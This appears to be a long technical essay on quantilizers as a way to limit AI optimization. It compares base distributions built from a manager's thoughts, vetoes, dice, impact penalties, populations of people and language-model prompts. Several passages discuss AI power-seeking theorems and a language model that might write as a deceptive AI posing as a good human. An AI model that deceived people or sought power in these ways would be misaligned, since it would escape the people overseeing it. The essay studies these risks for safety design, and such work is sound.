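In the newest chess study, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026), 92 club players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four minutes to settle on the best. They came up with 2.2 moves on average and kept their first choice only 37.3% of the time. Their first moves were not significantly better than later ones. The study repeated *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (Medvegy, Raab and colleagues, 2022), in which 34 stronger players, some of them grandmasters, averaged 3.11 moves, and the quality fell from the first move they thought of to the third. So good options may come to mind first only for real experts, and the evidence for that comes from a small sample.

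The 2026 study also supports the claim that people miss plans because they don't think of them. In each position, the 92 players together named between 11 and 19 different moves as the best one, though each player had considered only two or three. A typical player therefore probably never considered most of the moves that others of similar strength thought best.

These small numbers matter for the 2019 commenter's problem. Suppose a perfect predictor predicts that tomorrow Ana will think of rescheduling, then of the depot, and then decide to reschedule. The distribution over her choice is a point mass, but her list of thoughts still has two entries. If a designer gives each entry a probability of 0.5, a 0.5-quantilizer will always pick the depot. Better prediction doesn't remove this spread, because Ana has several thoughts while making one decision.

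But only a few options occur to Ana at a time. If she thinks of three plans, a quantilizer can do no better than the best of those three, which is likely to be far worse than the best of a million. If she thinks only of rescheduling, the base distribution is again a point mass. A designer could get a longer list by pooling her thoughts from many mornings, but the quantilizer might then suggest a plan that was good on an earlier day and no longer makes sense.

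### Which options come to mind

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value* that the options that occur to people aren't a random selection. On their account, people generate options according to how well each has worked in general, then choose among them according to how well each suits the occasion. They tested this in nine experiments with 3,972 people. If they are right, a plan's absence from Ana's thoughts may tell us something about the plan.

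In the first, 185 people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the restrictions.

| | Foods that came to mind | Foods that people chose |
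|---|---|---|
| Above the midpoint for suitability | 49% | 85% |
| Below the midpoint for suitability | 33% | 3% |

By contrast, 66% of the foods that came to mind were rated above the midpoint for general liking, and only 13% were rated below it. People thought mainly of food they liked and then ruled out the dishes they couldn't chew.

Three further experiments, with about 1,000 people in total, used the months of the year. Participants first learned how many points each month was worth, and then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet. Morris and colleagues told them that the points no longer mattered. Months that had been worth more still came to mind somewhat more often, but once a month had come to mind, its old value had no detectable effect on whether people chose it. In another experiment, some people had to name their favourite meal, and others the meal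 they would least like someone to cook for them. The second group were over six times as likely to think of a dish they liked as the first group were to think of one they disliked. Morris and colleagues also cite research by Adam Bear, Joshua Knobe and others which suggests that value influences what comes to mind in moral judgement and memory.

This partly supports the writer's claim. A plan that is usually poor but suits today may never occur to Ana, even though she has nothing against using it. Not thinking of it is also reasonable. In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, where evaluating each one took time, Morris and colleagues found that agents usually did best by considering 2 to 12 of them.

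But the findings also suggest that people don't miss plans merely by chance. If plans come to mind because they have worked before, others may not come to mind because they have not. The second depot may no longer occur to Ana because parcels went missing there two years ago. She didn't decide against it this morning, and she may not remember the parcels, but the fact that she didn't think of it is still some evidence that using it could cause harm. A designer who adds the depot back to her options loses that evidence unless Ana recalls the trouble when she sees the plan.

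One experiment gives some support to the idea that thoughts are more varied than choices. Morris and colleagues asked 105 people how often they ate each food and how much they liked it. Liking predicted which foods came to mind about three times as strongly as frequency did. A model of Ana's thoughts should therefore differ from a model of her past choices, giving more probability to plans she thinks well of but seldom uses. But liking and frequency were closely related, so the difference may be modest.

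### Quantilizing over thoughts

Suppose that, over many mornings when vans are short, 60% of the plans Ana thinks of are to reschedule the drivers (A), 30% are to use the depot (B) and 10% are to falsify the log (C). She may think of falsifying the log without being tempted to do it, since most people can think of dishonest shortcuts in their own job.

If a designer uses these frequencies as the base distribution, fraud fills the whole top tenth, so a 0.1-quantilizer falsifies the log every time. The cost bound allows this because it permits 10 times the base's expected cost of 0.1, which is 1. The options that occur to people lack the safety of the ones they act on. In the dental experiment, a third of the dinners that came to mind were unsuitable.

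So the designer keeps only the plans that Ana would accept. Let G(a) be the share of her thoughts that are plan a, and v(a) the probability that she accepts a when she sees it. The base distribution is then

γ(a) = G(a) · v(a) / Z,

where Z is the sum of G(a) · v(a) over all plans, or the share of her thoughts that she would accept. Suppose she always accepts A and B, and accepts C once in 10,000 times. Then Z is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.00001 = 0.90001, and the base gives A a probability of about 0.667, B about 0.333 and C about 0.000011. A 0.1-quantilizer over this base uses the depot more than 99.9% of the time and falsifies the log about 0.01% of the time.

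The depot is now 30,000 times as likely as fraud, which is far better than the nine times given by Ana's original predictor. Ana rarely chooses the depot because she prefers rescheduling, and she rarely chooses fraud because she would be ashamed of it. A record of her choices doesn't separate these two reasons. Starting from the plans that occur to her gives a wide range of options, and her veto makes that range safer by removing only the plans she objects to.

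The cost bound shows how much depends on the veto. Substituting the new base into it gives

expected cost ≤ (1/(q·Z)) · Σ G(a) · v(a) · c(a).

If Ana accepts each harmful plan with probability at most ε, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most ε/(q·Z) times the expected cost of acting on a random thought. In the example, this is 0.0001/(0.1 × 0.90001) × 0.1, or about 0.00011. Dividing by Z matters if Ana rejects most of her thoughts, say 99%, because the few harmful plans she accepts then make up a much larger share of what remains.

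The next table shows how often the quantilizer falsifies the log if Ana's veto is weaker than the example assumes.

| Ana accepts fraud | q = 0.3 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| always (no veto) | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 time in 10 | 3.7% | 11% | 100% |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.37% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.037% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 0.0037% | 0.011% | 0.11% |

If there is any veto, q = 0.3 is enough to stop the quantilizer from rescheduling the drivers, so the company has no reason to go lower. With the original predictor, the company needed q = 0.0001 to prevent the rescheduling.

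The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. In the dental experiment, which is a rough comparison, the share of unsuitable dinners fell about tenfold between what people thought of and what they chose. People surely refuse fraud more firmly than they refuse an unsuitable dinner, but nobody has measured by how much. To be 95% confident that Ana accepts fraud less than once in 10,000 times, the company would have to show her about 30,000 fraudulent plans and see her refuse them all.

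### What Ana has to be asked

The wording of the veto matters a great deal, because Ana has to judge whether a plan is acceptable. If she thinks she is being asked whether it is the best plan available, she will turn down the depot because she prefers to reschedule. Suppose she then accepts B as rarely as C, once in 10,000 times. The base distribution gives A a probability of more than 99.99%, and a 0.1-quantilizer reschedules the drivers 99.9% of the time. A veto that compares plans therefore reproduces the point mass on her own choice.

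The simplest veto is to ask Ana herself. The system can draw ten of her thoughts at random, rank them by U, and show her the plans from the highest-scoring down until she accepts one. With the figures above, she ends up with the depot about 97% of the time. In almost all the remaining cases, the depot isn't among the ten and she ends up with rescheduling. Fraud gets through only about once in 15,000 times, because it must be among the ten, which happens about 65% of the time, and she must then accept it. She answers at most three questions, because there are only three plans.

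Asking Ana on the day also deals with the earlier problem of a predictor that had no information about whether the depot was open and sent drivers there when it was closed. Thoughts collected on other mornings lack that information too, but Ana can reject the depot when she knows it is closed.

The system must not keep offering the person new versions of a plan she has refused. If it offered the same fraud in 100 different wordings and she judged each one afresh, she would accept one of them about 1% of the time, and real people also get tired of saying no.

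### Plans that get past the veto

The harmful plans that survive selection tend to be ones Ana doesn't recognize as harmful. Suppose that one in a hundred of her thoughts about falsifying the log makes it sound legitimate, such as entering the planned delivery times because the auditors seem to want them. She accepts this version half the time and open fraud once in 10,000 times, as before. A 0.1-quantilizer now falsifies the log 0.57% of the time, about 50 times as often as it would without the legitimate-sounding version. In about 98% of those cases, Ana has been fooled. If q falls to 0.0005, the system falsifies the log every time.

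The quantilizer still does better here than a maximizer would. A system that searched every possible plan for the highest-scoring one Ana would approve would tend to find the most convincing fraud. The quantilizer can make a convincing fraud at most 1/q times as likely as it is among the thoughts Ana would accept, but this protects her only if the thoughts are her own. If an optimizing program writes the proposals, G no longer describes anything about Ana, and her veto has to stop plans of a kind she may never have seen.

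The new base also gives less protection against harms that nobody has noticed. The case for a human base relied on evidence of what happened when people acted. Ana has rescheduled the drivers thousands of times, and the company would probably know by now if that did much damage. She has almost never used the depot, so the old base gave it almost no probability. The new base gives it a probability of a third based on her opinion. But her approval shows only that she can't see anything wrong, and if the loading bay is unsafe, she doesn't know and U doesn't account for it.

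### Predicting her answer

Ana may not have time to judge every delivery plan, and longer plans would take her longer. A designer could instead train a model to predict whether she would approve. The model would supply v(a), and the system could sample thousands of plans without asking her.

The predictor can be accurate at this stage without narrowing the base to one plan. A perfect predictor of Ana's approval accepts plans A and B, rejects C, and leaves the spread as it was, whereas a perfect predictor of her choices leaves only plan A. Better machine learning therefore improves this base, but not one that depends on a predictor's uncertainty.

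If the predictor is imperfect, its uncertainty about the person also enters the base distribution. Suppose the model gives Ana a 1% chance of accepting fraud, when the true figure is 0.01%. According to the table, a 0.1-quantilizer then falsifies the log 1.1% of the time, about a hundred times as often as it would with a correct model. The designer could apply the pessimistic rule described earlier and use Ana's lowest acceptance probability under any plausible hypothesis about her. This would block fraud as long as she refuses it under at least one of those hypotheses. It would also block the depot if she dislikes it under one of them, and the system would then have to ask her.

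Ana's ordinary records are poor training data for such a model because they show what she did but almost nothing about how she would respond to plans she never considered. The company would have to collect her answers to a wide range of proposals, including dishonest ones.

### Asking for options or modelling her thoughts

Finding out what comes to Ana's mind is harder than finding out what she approves of. Morris and colleagues had people report their thoughts immediately after deciding, because thinking aloud could have changed the decision, but they accept that memory may be imperfect. Ana might say that she never thought of the depot when in fact she dismissed it in half a second. She might also say that she turned it down because of the fuel, when neither the depot nor the fuel had occurred to her until somebody asked. If such reports are unreliable, a designer can't use them to separate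 the plans people rejected from the ones they overlooked.

The veto makes this less serious, because a plan that Ana accepts today can go into the base whether she rejected it yesterday or overlooked it. The designer still needs G, the frequency with which each plan comes to mind, and there are two obvious ways to estimate it.

One method is to ask Ana for options before she decides. This needs no predictor, and she can leave out anything she wouldn't accept. But her list will probably be short. When Morris and colleagues let people list up to eight foods they had considered, people typically gave between two and four. People report more options when they have more time, though the extra ones may not help. The young soccer players marked 2.59 moves on average with 30 seconds and 1.84 with 7.5 seconds, and their final choices were slightly worse with the longer time. If people also sort their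 ideas before they say anything, as Hepler's objection suggests they may, Ana's list would contain her favourite and a few similar options. The list also has no probabilities, so someone has to decide how much weight each entry gets, for instance by drawing lots.

The other way is to model Ana's thoughts. A good model could draw a million of them, including ideas that come to her only once a year, which is much closer to what quantilizers need. But thoughts leave no record. A model trained on what Ana reports would miss whatever she leaves out, and one trained on what she does would have to infer her thoughts from her choices, under assumptions like Manzini and Mariotti's. Where data are missing, the model has to guess, and the 2019 commenter's complaint about poor predictors applies again. The veto would catch many of the bad guesses, but it couldn't restore good ideas that the model had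 failed to attribute to her.

For now, asking Ana seems the better choice where a handful of options is enough, because her real list can't contain a plan that only a faulty model would attribute to her. The company would get the best of three or four plans instead of Ana's usual one. That gain is modest, but it is enough in the delivery example if the depot is on the list.

If it isn't, neither method helps. A plan that would never occur to Ana has G(a) = 0, so its base probability is zero even if she would gladly accept it. For example, she may not know that the second depot exists. Smaldino and Richerson (2012), in *The Origins of Options*, point out that research on decisions mostly gives people a ready-made set of options, and that models of search can't explain where new options come from. Until someone can explain that, a model of Ana's thoughts will mostly recombine plans she has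 already had.

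## Deliberate randomness, and a distribution that needs no human model

The 2019 commenter's own suggestion was that the person act unpredictably on purpose. Whether this works depends on how Ana makes herself unpredictable, not on which plans occur to her.

### Random choices made in the head

People are bad at being random without help. People asked to invent a series of coin tosses typically switch between heads and tails around 60% of the time instead of 50%, apparently because long runs don't look random to them. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Mark Walker and John Wooders found that even professional tennis players changed the direction of their serves too often, though a predictable serve helps the opponent. Practice can reduce the problem. In a 1986 experiment by Allen Neuringer, students learned to produce sequences that passed several statistical tests of randomness after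 a computer repeatedly showed them their results on those tests.

For a single toss, the habit hardly matters. A predictor that uses only Ana's 60% switching rate gives the next toss probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which is far from a point mass. Over 20 imagined tosses, enough to pick one plan from about a million, the probabilities become very uneven, though the cost bound still holds. Strict alternation starting with heads would come up about once in 33,000 attempts, and 20 heads in a row about once in 73 million.

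More seriously, an imagined toss still happens in Ana's brain, so a predictor that can foresee her careful decisions could presumably foresee the toss too. Passing statistical tests wouldn't show that her tosses are unpredictable, since the digits of pi also look random and anyone can calculate them. Trying to be unpredictable is also a poor way to choose a delivery plan, because if Ana only wanted to surprise the predictor, she might send every van to the wrong city.

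### A list and a die

Both difficulties go away if Ana writes down 20 plans she would accept and rolls a 20-sided die to choose one. A perfect predictor of Ana can predict the list, but if it can't predict the roll, it has to give each plan a probability of 1/20, and more data about Ana won't change that. Sampling is also easy, because anyone with the list can roll a die.

A 1/20-quantilizer over this base always takes the highest-scoring plan on Ana's list, so it is maximizing U over the list and the die no longer affects the result. Suppose one plan sends vans past a school at closing time, which Ana hasn't considered and U doesn't include. If the shortcut also makes this the fastest plan, a 1/20-quantilizer chooses it every day. A 1/4-quantilizer picks among the top five plans, so it chooses this one one day in five. Ana would choose it one day in twenty by rolling her die.

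Even a careful list leaves a substantial risk. If each of the 20 plans independently has a 1% chance of containing a hidden harm that also lifts it to the top of the ranking, there is an 18% chance that at least one does, and therefore that a 1/20-quantilizer chooses a harmful plan. The chance of choosing a harmful plan is about 4% for a 1/4-quantilizer and 1% for the die alone.

It also matters whether Ana really rolls the die. If she does, on 19 days out of 20 she follows a plan other than the one she thinks best, at some loss to the company. But over 250 working days she would try each plan about 12 times, which would reveal some harms that nobody foresaw. A base distribution built only on her approval lacks this evidence.

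If she only imagines rolling, the company spends nothing and learns nothing, and the predictor has no record of whether she would follow through. Many people roll again when they dislike the result, which would reduce the spread of the base distribution but probably make it safer, because rolling again works as a second veto.

### A die roll as a message

Suppose Ana receives a random number s between 1 and N and carries out the plan f(s). A quantilizer with q = 1/N selects the number whose plan scores highest. An optimizer that could secretly choose Ana's number would select the same one. So quantilizing over a person who acts on a random number is equivalent to letting an optimizer send that person log₂(1/q) bits. This is about 4.3 bits for a 20-sided die and about 20 bits for a choice among a million plans, slightly more than the information in four random letters.

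If Ana's random number is longer than that, the equivalence is only approximate. The quantilizer then picks at random from the best fraction q of the possible numbers. To imitate it, the optimizer and Ana can share a table of random numbers, and the optimizer sends her the position of the best entry. When q is small, a table with 1/q entries has about a 63% chance of containing a number from the best fraction q. If the optimizer can send three more bits, the table can be eight times as long, and the chance rises above 99.9%.

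To make the cost bound more concrete, the company can ask how much harm someone could do by choosing the number that Ana believes is random. Each extra bit halves q and so doubles the upper bound on the expected cost.

A critic of quantilizers used a similar equivalence to argue against them. The critic's base was a broad distribution over strategies that favours those with short descriptions. With that base, an optimizer limited to strategies of n bits does about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ, give or take a fixed number of bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and found this unsatisfactory, so the critic concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

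The equivalence seems right, but how worrying it is depends on what receives the bits. One of the critic's strategies is to walk to a computer, type in a program and attach whatever equipment the program needs. If the receiver will do anything the message describes, a short message might start something very powerful. Ana is protected because her number 17 can only select plan 17 on her list. She would lose that protection if she used the number more freely, for instance to pick a random page of a programming manual and run whatever code she found there.

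Ana's beliefs about the number matter too. In the predictor's model of her, plan 17 came up by luck, so she has no particular reason to suspect it. In reality, a system selected plan 17 because it scored highest. If she knew that, she might check the plan more carefully.

### A million plans from sixty parts

People typically report thinking of two to four options, far fewer than twenty, and nobody is going to write a million plans. But Ana could write ten options for each of six parts of a plan, such as the start times, the routes, the drivers, the depot, what to do with late parcels and how to fill in the log. That is only 60 lines, and rolling a ten-sided die for each part would give each of the million possible combinations the same probability.

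She has vetted the 60 options individually, but not the million plans they can form. At one minute per plan, checking every plan would take about eight years of full-time work. At the same rate, she could check all 1,500 pairs of options from different parts in 25 hours, and all 20,000 sets of three in about two months. She would still miss harms that arise only when four or more options are combined.

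Suppose one of her options is to leave late parcels with a courier, who may deliver them the next day. Another is to log a parcel as delivered when the courier signs for it. Each could be reasonable by itself, since couriers often deliver within the hour. Together they record undelivered parcels as on time, which amounts to falsifying the log without anyone deciding to. One combination in a hundred contains this pair. If the pair lifts all those combinations to the top of the ranking, any quantilizer with q of 0.01 or less always chooses one of them.

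Ana might notice this if she rolled the dice herself and read the result before acting on it. The company can get much of the same protection by showing her the plan the quantilizer selects, so she has only one plan to read. Like any veto, this helps only with harms she recognizes.

Combining parts can also help less than it seems to. If each part adds to U separately, the best of the million plans is just the best option for each part, which can be found by comparing ten options six times. The bound on expected cost would still be a million times the base's expected cost. The larger list improves on this only when the parts affect one another, in which case nobody can judge a plan from its parts.

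### Weighting actions by their impact

Another suggestion in the 2019 thread was to build the distribution without modelling people, giving each action a probability that depends on how little it would change the world, as measured by attainable utility preservation. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes this method as rewarding a system for its task while penalizing it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks.

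For instance, a robot crossing a room might kick a credit card under a fridge, because nobody thought to penalize kicking credit cards. It would be hard to list every such accident, but many of them make other tasks harder. Spilled paint gets in the way of any task that requires a clean floor. The penalty for an action a can be written as

penalty(a) = Σ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)|,

where the sum runs over the other tasks, and Vᵢ is how well the system could do task i after taking the action or after doing nothing. Because of the absolute value, the system pays for gaining abilities as well as for losing them.

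The hope is that a system which can still do many arbitrary tasks can also still do the task its designers should have given it, so they can correct their mistake before it becomes irreversible. Turner found that the method produced cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds, even when the other tasks were random. It also worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. Turner doesn't claim in the thesis that the method reliably prevents a system from seeking power.

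A designer could turn penalties into a base distribution by giving each action a weight of exp(−penalty) and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the penalties are 0 for doing nothing, 1 for rescheduling the drivers, 2 for using the depot and 5 for falsifying the log. Doing nothing has the lowest score because it delivers the fewest parcels.

| Action | Penalty | Weight | Base distribution | 0.1-quantilizer |
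|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 66.2% | 0% |
| Reschedule (A) | 1 | 0.368 | 24.4% | 5.9% |
| Use the depot (B) | 2 | 0.135 | 9.0% | 89.6% |
| Falsify the log (C) | 5 | 0.007 | 0.4% | 4.5% |

With Ana's original predictor, that much use of the depot required a q of 0.0001 and came with fraud 10% of the time. Here a q of 0.1 is enough, and fraud is less than half as common. If the designer also doubled all the penalties, the depot would be about 400 times as likely as fraud under the base, compared with 20 times in the table. A quantilizer with q = 0.016 would then use the depot 99% of the time and falsify the log 0.25% of the time. Better predictors of Ana would not change the results from this base.

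This depends on the penalties, however, and fraud may not get a high one. Using a second depot moves vans, drivers and parcels around a city, while falsifying the log changes a few numbers in a file. Unless some of the other tasks need an accurate log, falsifying it may hardly change the system's ability to do them. If the penalty for plan C were 0.5, the base distribution would give it a probability of 29%, and a 0.1-quantilizer would falsify the log every time. A designer could add a task such as passing an audit, but would have to think of this kind of harm first.

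### How many actions there are

The weights also depend on how the designer counts actions. Suppose the list includes 1,000 more actions that change almost nothing, such as straightening a pen or waiting a minute, each with a penalty of 0. They score no better than doing nothing, but together they now have nearly all the probability. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses one of them 99.5% of the time. To get the depot's probability back to 90%, the company has to make q about 660 times smaller.

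This dilution is not dangerous in itself, because the extra actions also make fraud about 660 times rarer in the base, so the limit on the expected cost is the same after the company lowers q. It does make sampling harder. It also shows that a value of q has no meaning until someone fixes the list of actions, since a 0.1-quantilizer optimizes strongly with four actions but is nearly useless with a thousand.

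Adding versions of a harmful action is much worse. If the list contains 1,000 ways of falsifying the log, each with a penalty of 5, together they get 82% of the base distribution, and a 0.1-quantilizer always falsifies the log. A parent raised a similar worry in an online discussion of quantilizers. Their children earn points for trying new foods, and the family often argues over which trivial changes make an old food new.

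A human base has less of this problem, because 1,000 wordings of Ana's email share the probability that she chooses that plan, whereas impact weights give each wording its own full weight. The difference is much larger with realistic actions. There are about 10²⁸⁶ strings of 200 letters and spaces, and nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody could act on. Each of these would have very little impact as an email and so get nearly the highest possible weight, and the system would almost never draw a readable plan.

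A designer could keep a model of Ana and adjust it by multiplying each predicted probability by exp(−penalty). With the original predictor and the penalties from the table, the depot would become about 180 times as likely as fraud, up from 9 times. A quantilizer with q of about 1/30,000 would then use the depot more than 99% of the time. The adjustment improves the mix of rare plans but doesn't make them more common overall.

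### Compared with penalizing impact directly

Someone in the thread asked what this proposal gained over ordinary reinforcement learning with the impact penalty built into the reward. The person who replied said that a quantilizer would be mild in how it chooses as well as in its effects on the world. They suggested this might avoid problems with inner optimizers, which are learned systems that do their own searching for ways to achieve some goal, but admitted they hadn't thought much beyond that.

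In the delivery example, a direct penalty can do better. Suppose the scores are 0 for doing nothing, 40 parcels for rescheduling, 50 for the depot and 60 for the falsified log, and the system maximizes

U(a) − λ · penalty(a),

where λ sets how strict the penalty is. If λ is above 40, the system does nothing. Between 10 and 40 it reschedules the drivers, and between 3⅓ and 10 it uses the depot every time and never falsifies the log. Only below 3⅓ does it choose fraud. A cautious designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the plans became useful, but would have to stop before the system switched from the depot to fraud.

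The quantilizer does better when the score is badly wrong. Suppose the falsified log can show 1,000 parcels. The direct method now falsifies the log for any λ below 200 and does nothing for any λ above it, so no setting makes it use the depot. The 0.1-quantilizer still falsifies the log only 4.5% of the time, because it uses only the ranking and plan C already ranked highest. But both methods fail if the error in the penalty is large enough. If plan C mistakenly gets a penalty of 0, the direct method falsifies the log at every λ, and so does the 0.1-quantilizer.

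The claim that the system is mild on the inside also assumes that it actually samples from the base distribution. It can do that when there are only four actions to choose from. If useful actions are too rare to sample, training a system to find them could produce the inner optimizers that the proposal was meant to avoid.

### A uniform base distribution

The simplest base distribution that needs no human model treats every possibility as equally likely. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* includes a theorem about quantilizers that do this over outcomes, the results a system could bring about. The theorem concerns what happens when someone rearranges the utilities among those outcomes.

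In a Pac-Man example, the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. With a uniform base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 chooses the best outcome two-thirds of the time and the second best one-third of the time. It is therefore more likely to die than to survive in the two assignments where death has the highest utility, and more likely to survive in the other four.

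The quantilizer favours survival more often because survival leads to two outcomes and death to only one. More generally, if a larger set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller set, then for any initial assignment of utilities, at least n times as many rearrangements of those utilities make the quantilizer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. Staying active and acquiring resources usually makes more outcomes reachable, so most utility functions make the quantilizer favour doing both.

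Even the weakest quantilizer, at q = 1, survives two-thirds of the time while ignoring the utilities completely, because the tendency to survive is already in the base distribution. The paper compares choosing actions at random to turning a steering wheel at random, which won't get a driver far. It compares choosing outcomes at random to picking a random destination and driving there, which takes fuel and a clear road. Likewise, a system that picks a random future and then brings it about will probably need a lot of control over the world first.

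A uniform distribution over outcomes therefore fails the requirement that the base distribution have a low expected cost, while one over actions mostly produces aimless behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* acknowledges that the same kind of flexibility seems both less concerning and less useful when it applies to actions.

Impact weights would help with outcomes only if the penalties grew fast enough to offset the number of high-impact outcomes. Suppose doing nothing has a weight of 1, and every outcome that requires taking control has a penalty of 10, which gives it a weight of about 1/22,000. If there are more than 22,000 such outcomes, together they are more likely than doing nothing. A penalty of 20 raises the threshold to about 485 million, but there are surely more ways than that for the world to turn out.

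Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this kind don't show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Even if power helps with many goals, an agent won't necessarily pursue it at the expense of everything else. Money would help Thorstad achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorem also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the utilities, though designers would never choose most of them.

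This is a reasonable objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it gives little support to a uniform base. Thorstad's scruples make him very unlikely to rob a bank. In a uniform distribution over outcomes, a successful robbery is as likely as any other outcome, and only its score could make the quantilizer less likely to choose it. A distribution based on a person reflects that person's scruples, even those that nobody has written down.

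The theorem doesn't apply to Ana's original predictor, because its probabilities are too unequal. A 0.01-quantilizer over that predictor reschedules the drivers at least 99% of the time, whatever score the company supplies.

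## Many people, and language models trained on their writing

Ana nearly always reschedules the drivers, but another manager with the same vans and the same parcels might go straight to the second depot. A designer could therefore get variety by building the base distribution from many managers instead of one. If there are n managers, and manager i would take action a with probability γᵢ(a), the base is the average of their distributions:

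γ(a) = (1/n) · Σ γᵢ(a)

Suppose 1,000 completely predictable managers each face Ana's shortage of vans. Of these, 600 would reschedule the drivers (A), 380 would use the depot (B) and 20 would falsify the log (C). A perfect predictor that is given the manager's identity assigns a probability of 1 to a single plan. Without that information, its best prediction gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.38 and C 0.02. More data about how the managers behave won't narrow these probabilities, because the predictor can already predict each manager's choice. The spread doesn't require any manager to choose differently from one day to the next.

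| q | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 60% | 38% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer keeps the 100 managers whose plans score highest. Eighty of them use the depot and 20 falsify the log, so the quantilizer commits fraud one time in five. The population is much less careful than Ana, and its expected cost is 0.02, 2,000 times that of her original predictor. The quantilizer multiplies the population's expected cost by 10.

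But the company doesn't need to set q as low as 0.1. Two in five managers would choose something that scores higher than rescheduling, so a 0.4-quantilizer already avoids plan A, and it falsifies the log only 5% of the time. Ana's original predictor was a worse base once q was low enough to be useful, leading to fraud 10% of the time at q = 0.0001. This is because the managers choose the depot 19 times as often as fraud, while the predictor gave it only nine times the probability. A careless population can therefore make a better base than a careful person, as long as enough of its members choose the good plan and the company doesn't set q too low. These proportions are invented, though, and a trade in which many managers falsified logs would give a very different table.

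### Whose choices to include

The predictor has to estimate what each manager would do in Ana's position. If it simply learned from each manager's own records, the 380 who used a second depot might be the ones whose depot was open that day, and the system would again send drivers to a closed depot. Even managers who knew everything about tomorrow's vans would lack some of Ana's experience, such as her memory of parcels going missing.

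The company could leave out people with bad records. If it had caught 15 of the 20 managers who falsify logs and dropped them, a 0.1-quantilizer over the remaining 985 would commit fraud about 5% of the time instead of 20%. This helps only with harms the company already knows how to detect. If the depot's loading bay is unsafe and nobody has noticed, all 380 managers who use it stay in the base distribution.

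To include only the best managers, the company has to measure who is best. Suppose it picks the 100 with the highest share of parcels logged as on time. These are the same 80 depot users and 20 frauds that the 0.1-quantilizer kept, so the company has already quantilized once by choosing them. A 0.1-quantilizer over this group falsifies the log every time.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that AI agents with human-like agency could reproduce and amplify harmful human tendencies, since people sometimes deceive others to advance their own interests. A quantilizer limits this amplification to a factor of 1/q, but any large population will contain some of these tendencies, while a single careful person might have very few.

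Other managers' plans can also be combined with Ana's veto. Those managers might use a depot that she doesn't know exists, which could not appear in a plan drawn from a model of her own thoughts. If she accepts every honest plan and one in 10,000 fraudulent ones, a 0.1-quantilizer over the plans she accepts falsifies the log about 0.002% of the time. However, she may be worse at spotting the flaws in a stranger's plan than in her own.

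### Asking a language model what a good person would do

Few companies can study 1,000 managers, but people have written a great deal about how they handle problems at work, and language models learn to predict that kind of writing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, as an average over writers:

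p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) · p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is what comes next, and z is everything about the writer that the text doesn't state, such as their beliefs, mood and goals. This is the average over managers again, except that the weights depend on the context. A long life story in the context narrows the average to roughly one individual, while a few demographic facts still leave a wide range of people. So a prompt with enough detail about Ana would bring back the point mass.

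This population consists of whoever wrote the training text, presumably weighted by how much they wrote, rather than people the designer chose. Kang and colleagues leave open which groups it over- or under-represents.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 forum post, proposes using such a model as the base. The distribution it wants is

γ(a) = P(a | a good human attempts the task),

and it suggests getting this from a prompt which tells the model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish the task and is about to describe how. The post immediately raises a difficulty, which is that someone who isn't good but thinks they are would fit the prompt equally well.

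Without any selection, this base performs about as well as a random good person. In the post's second prompt, the person is also extremely capable. That might produce better plans, but it also makes harm more likely, because capable people can do more damage by accident. The post's example is a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also happens to make engineered pandemics easier.

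Drawing many samples and keeping the best makes this worse. The model may start to write as experts more capable than any who exist, or as the same biologist having the best insight of their life. It may also write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good human biologist, and nobody could tell the difference from the plan. Nobody has a record of how such characters behave, so the fact that people ordinarily behave well is no evidence that these characters' plans are safe.

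The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model, since whatever makes the system more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Quantilizing also takes a lot of compute, because a thousand samples provide only about ten bits of selection, and a developer might gain more from a larger model.

One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of system when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. They were never supposed to make generative models safer. The commenter expected the trade-off between safety and filtering to matter less than the danger of an unsafe training distribution. The example with the managers supports this, since moving from imitation to a 0.4-quantilizer multiplies the expected cost by 2.5, while replacing Ana with the population multiplies it by 2,000.

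### What a prompt costs

Adding a description to a prompt weakens the cost bound, even before anyone ranks a single plan. Let E be the event that the writer fits the description, and let p be its probability under the original distribution. Then for every action

γ(a | E) = γ(a and E) / p ≤ γ(a) / p.

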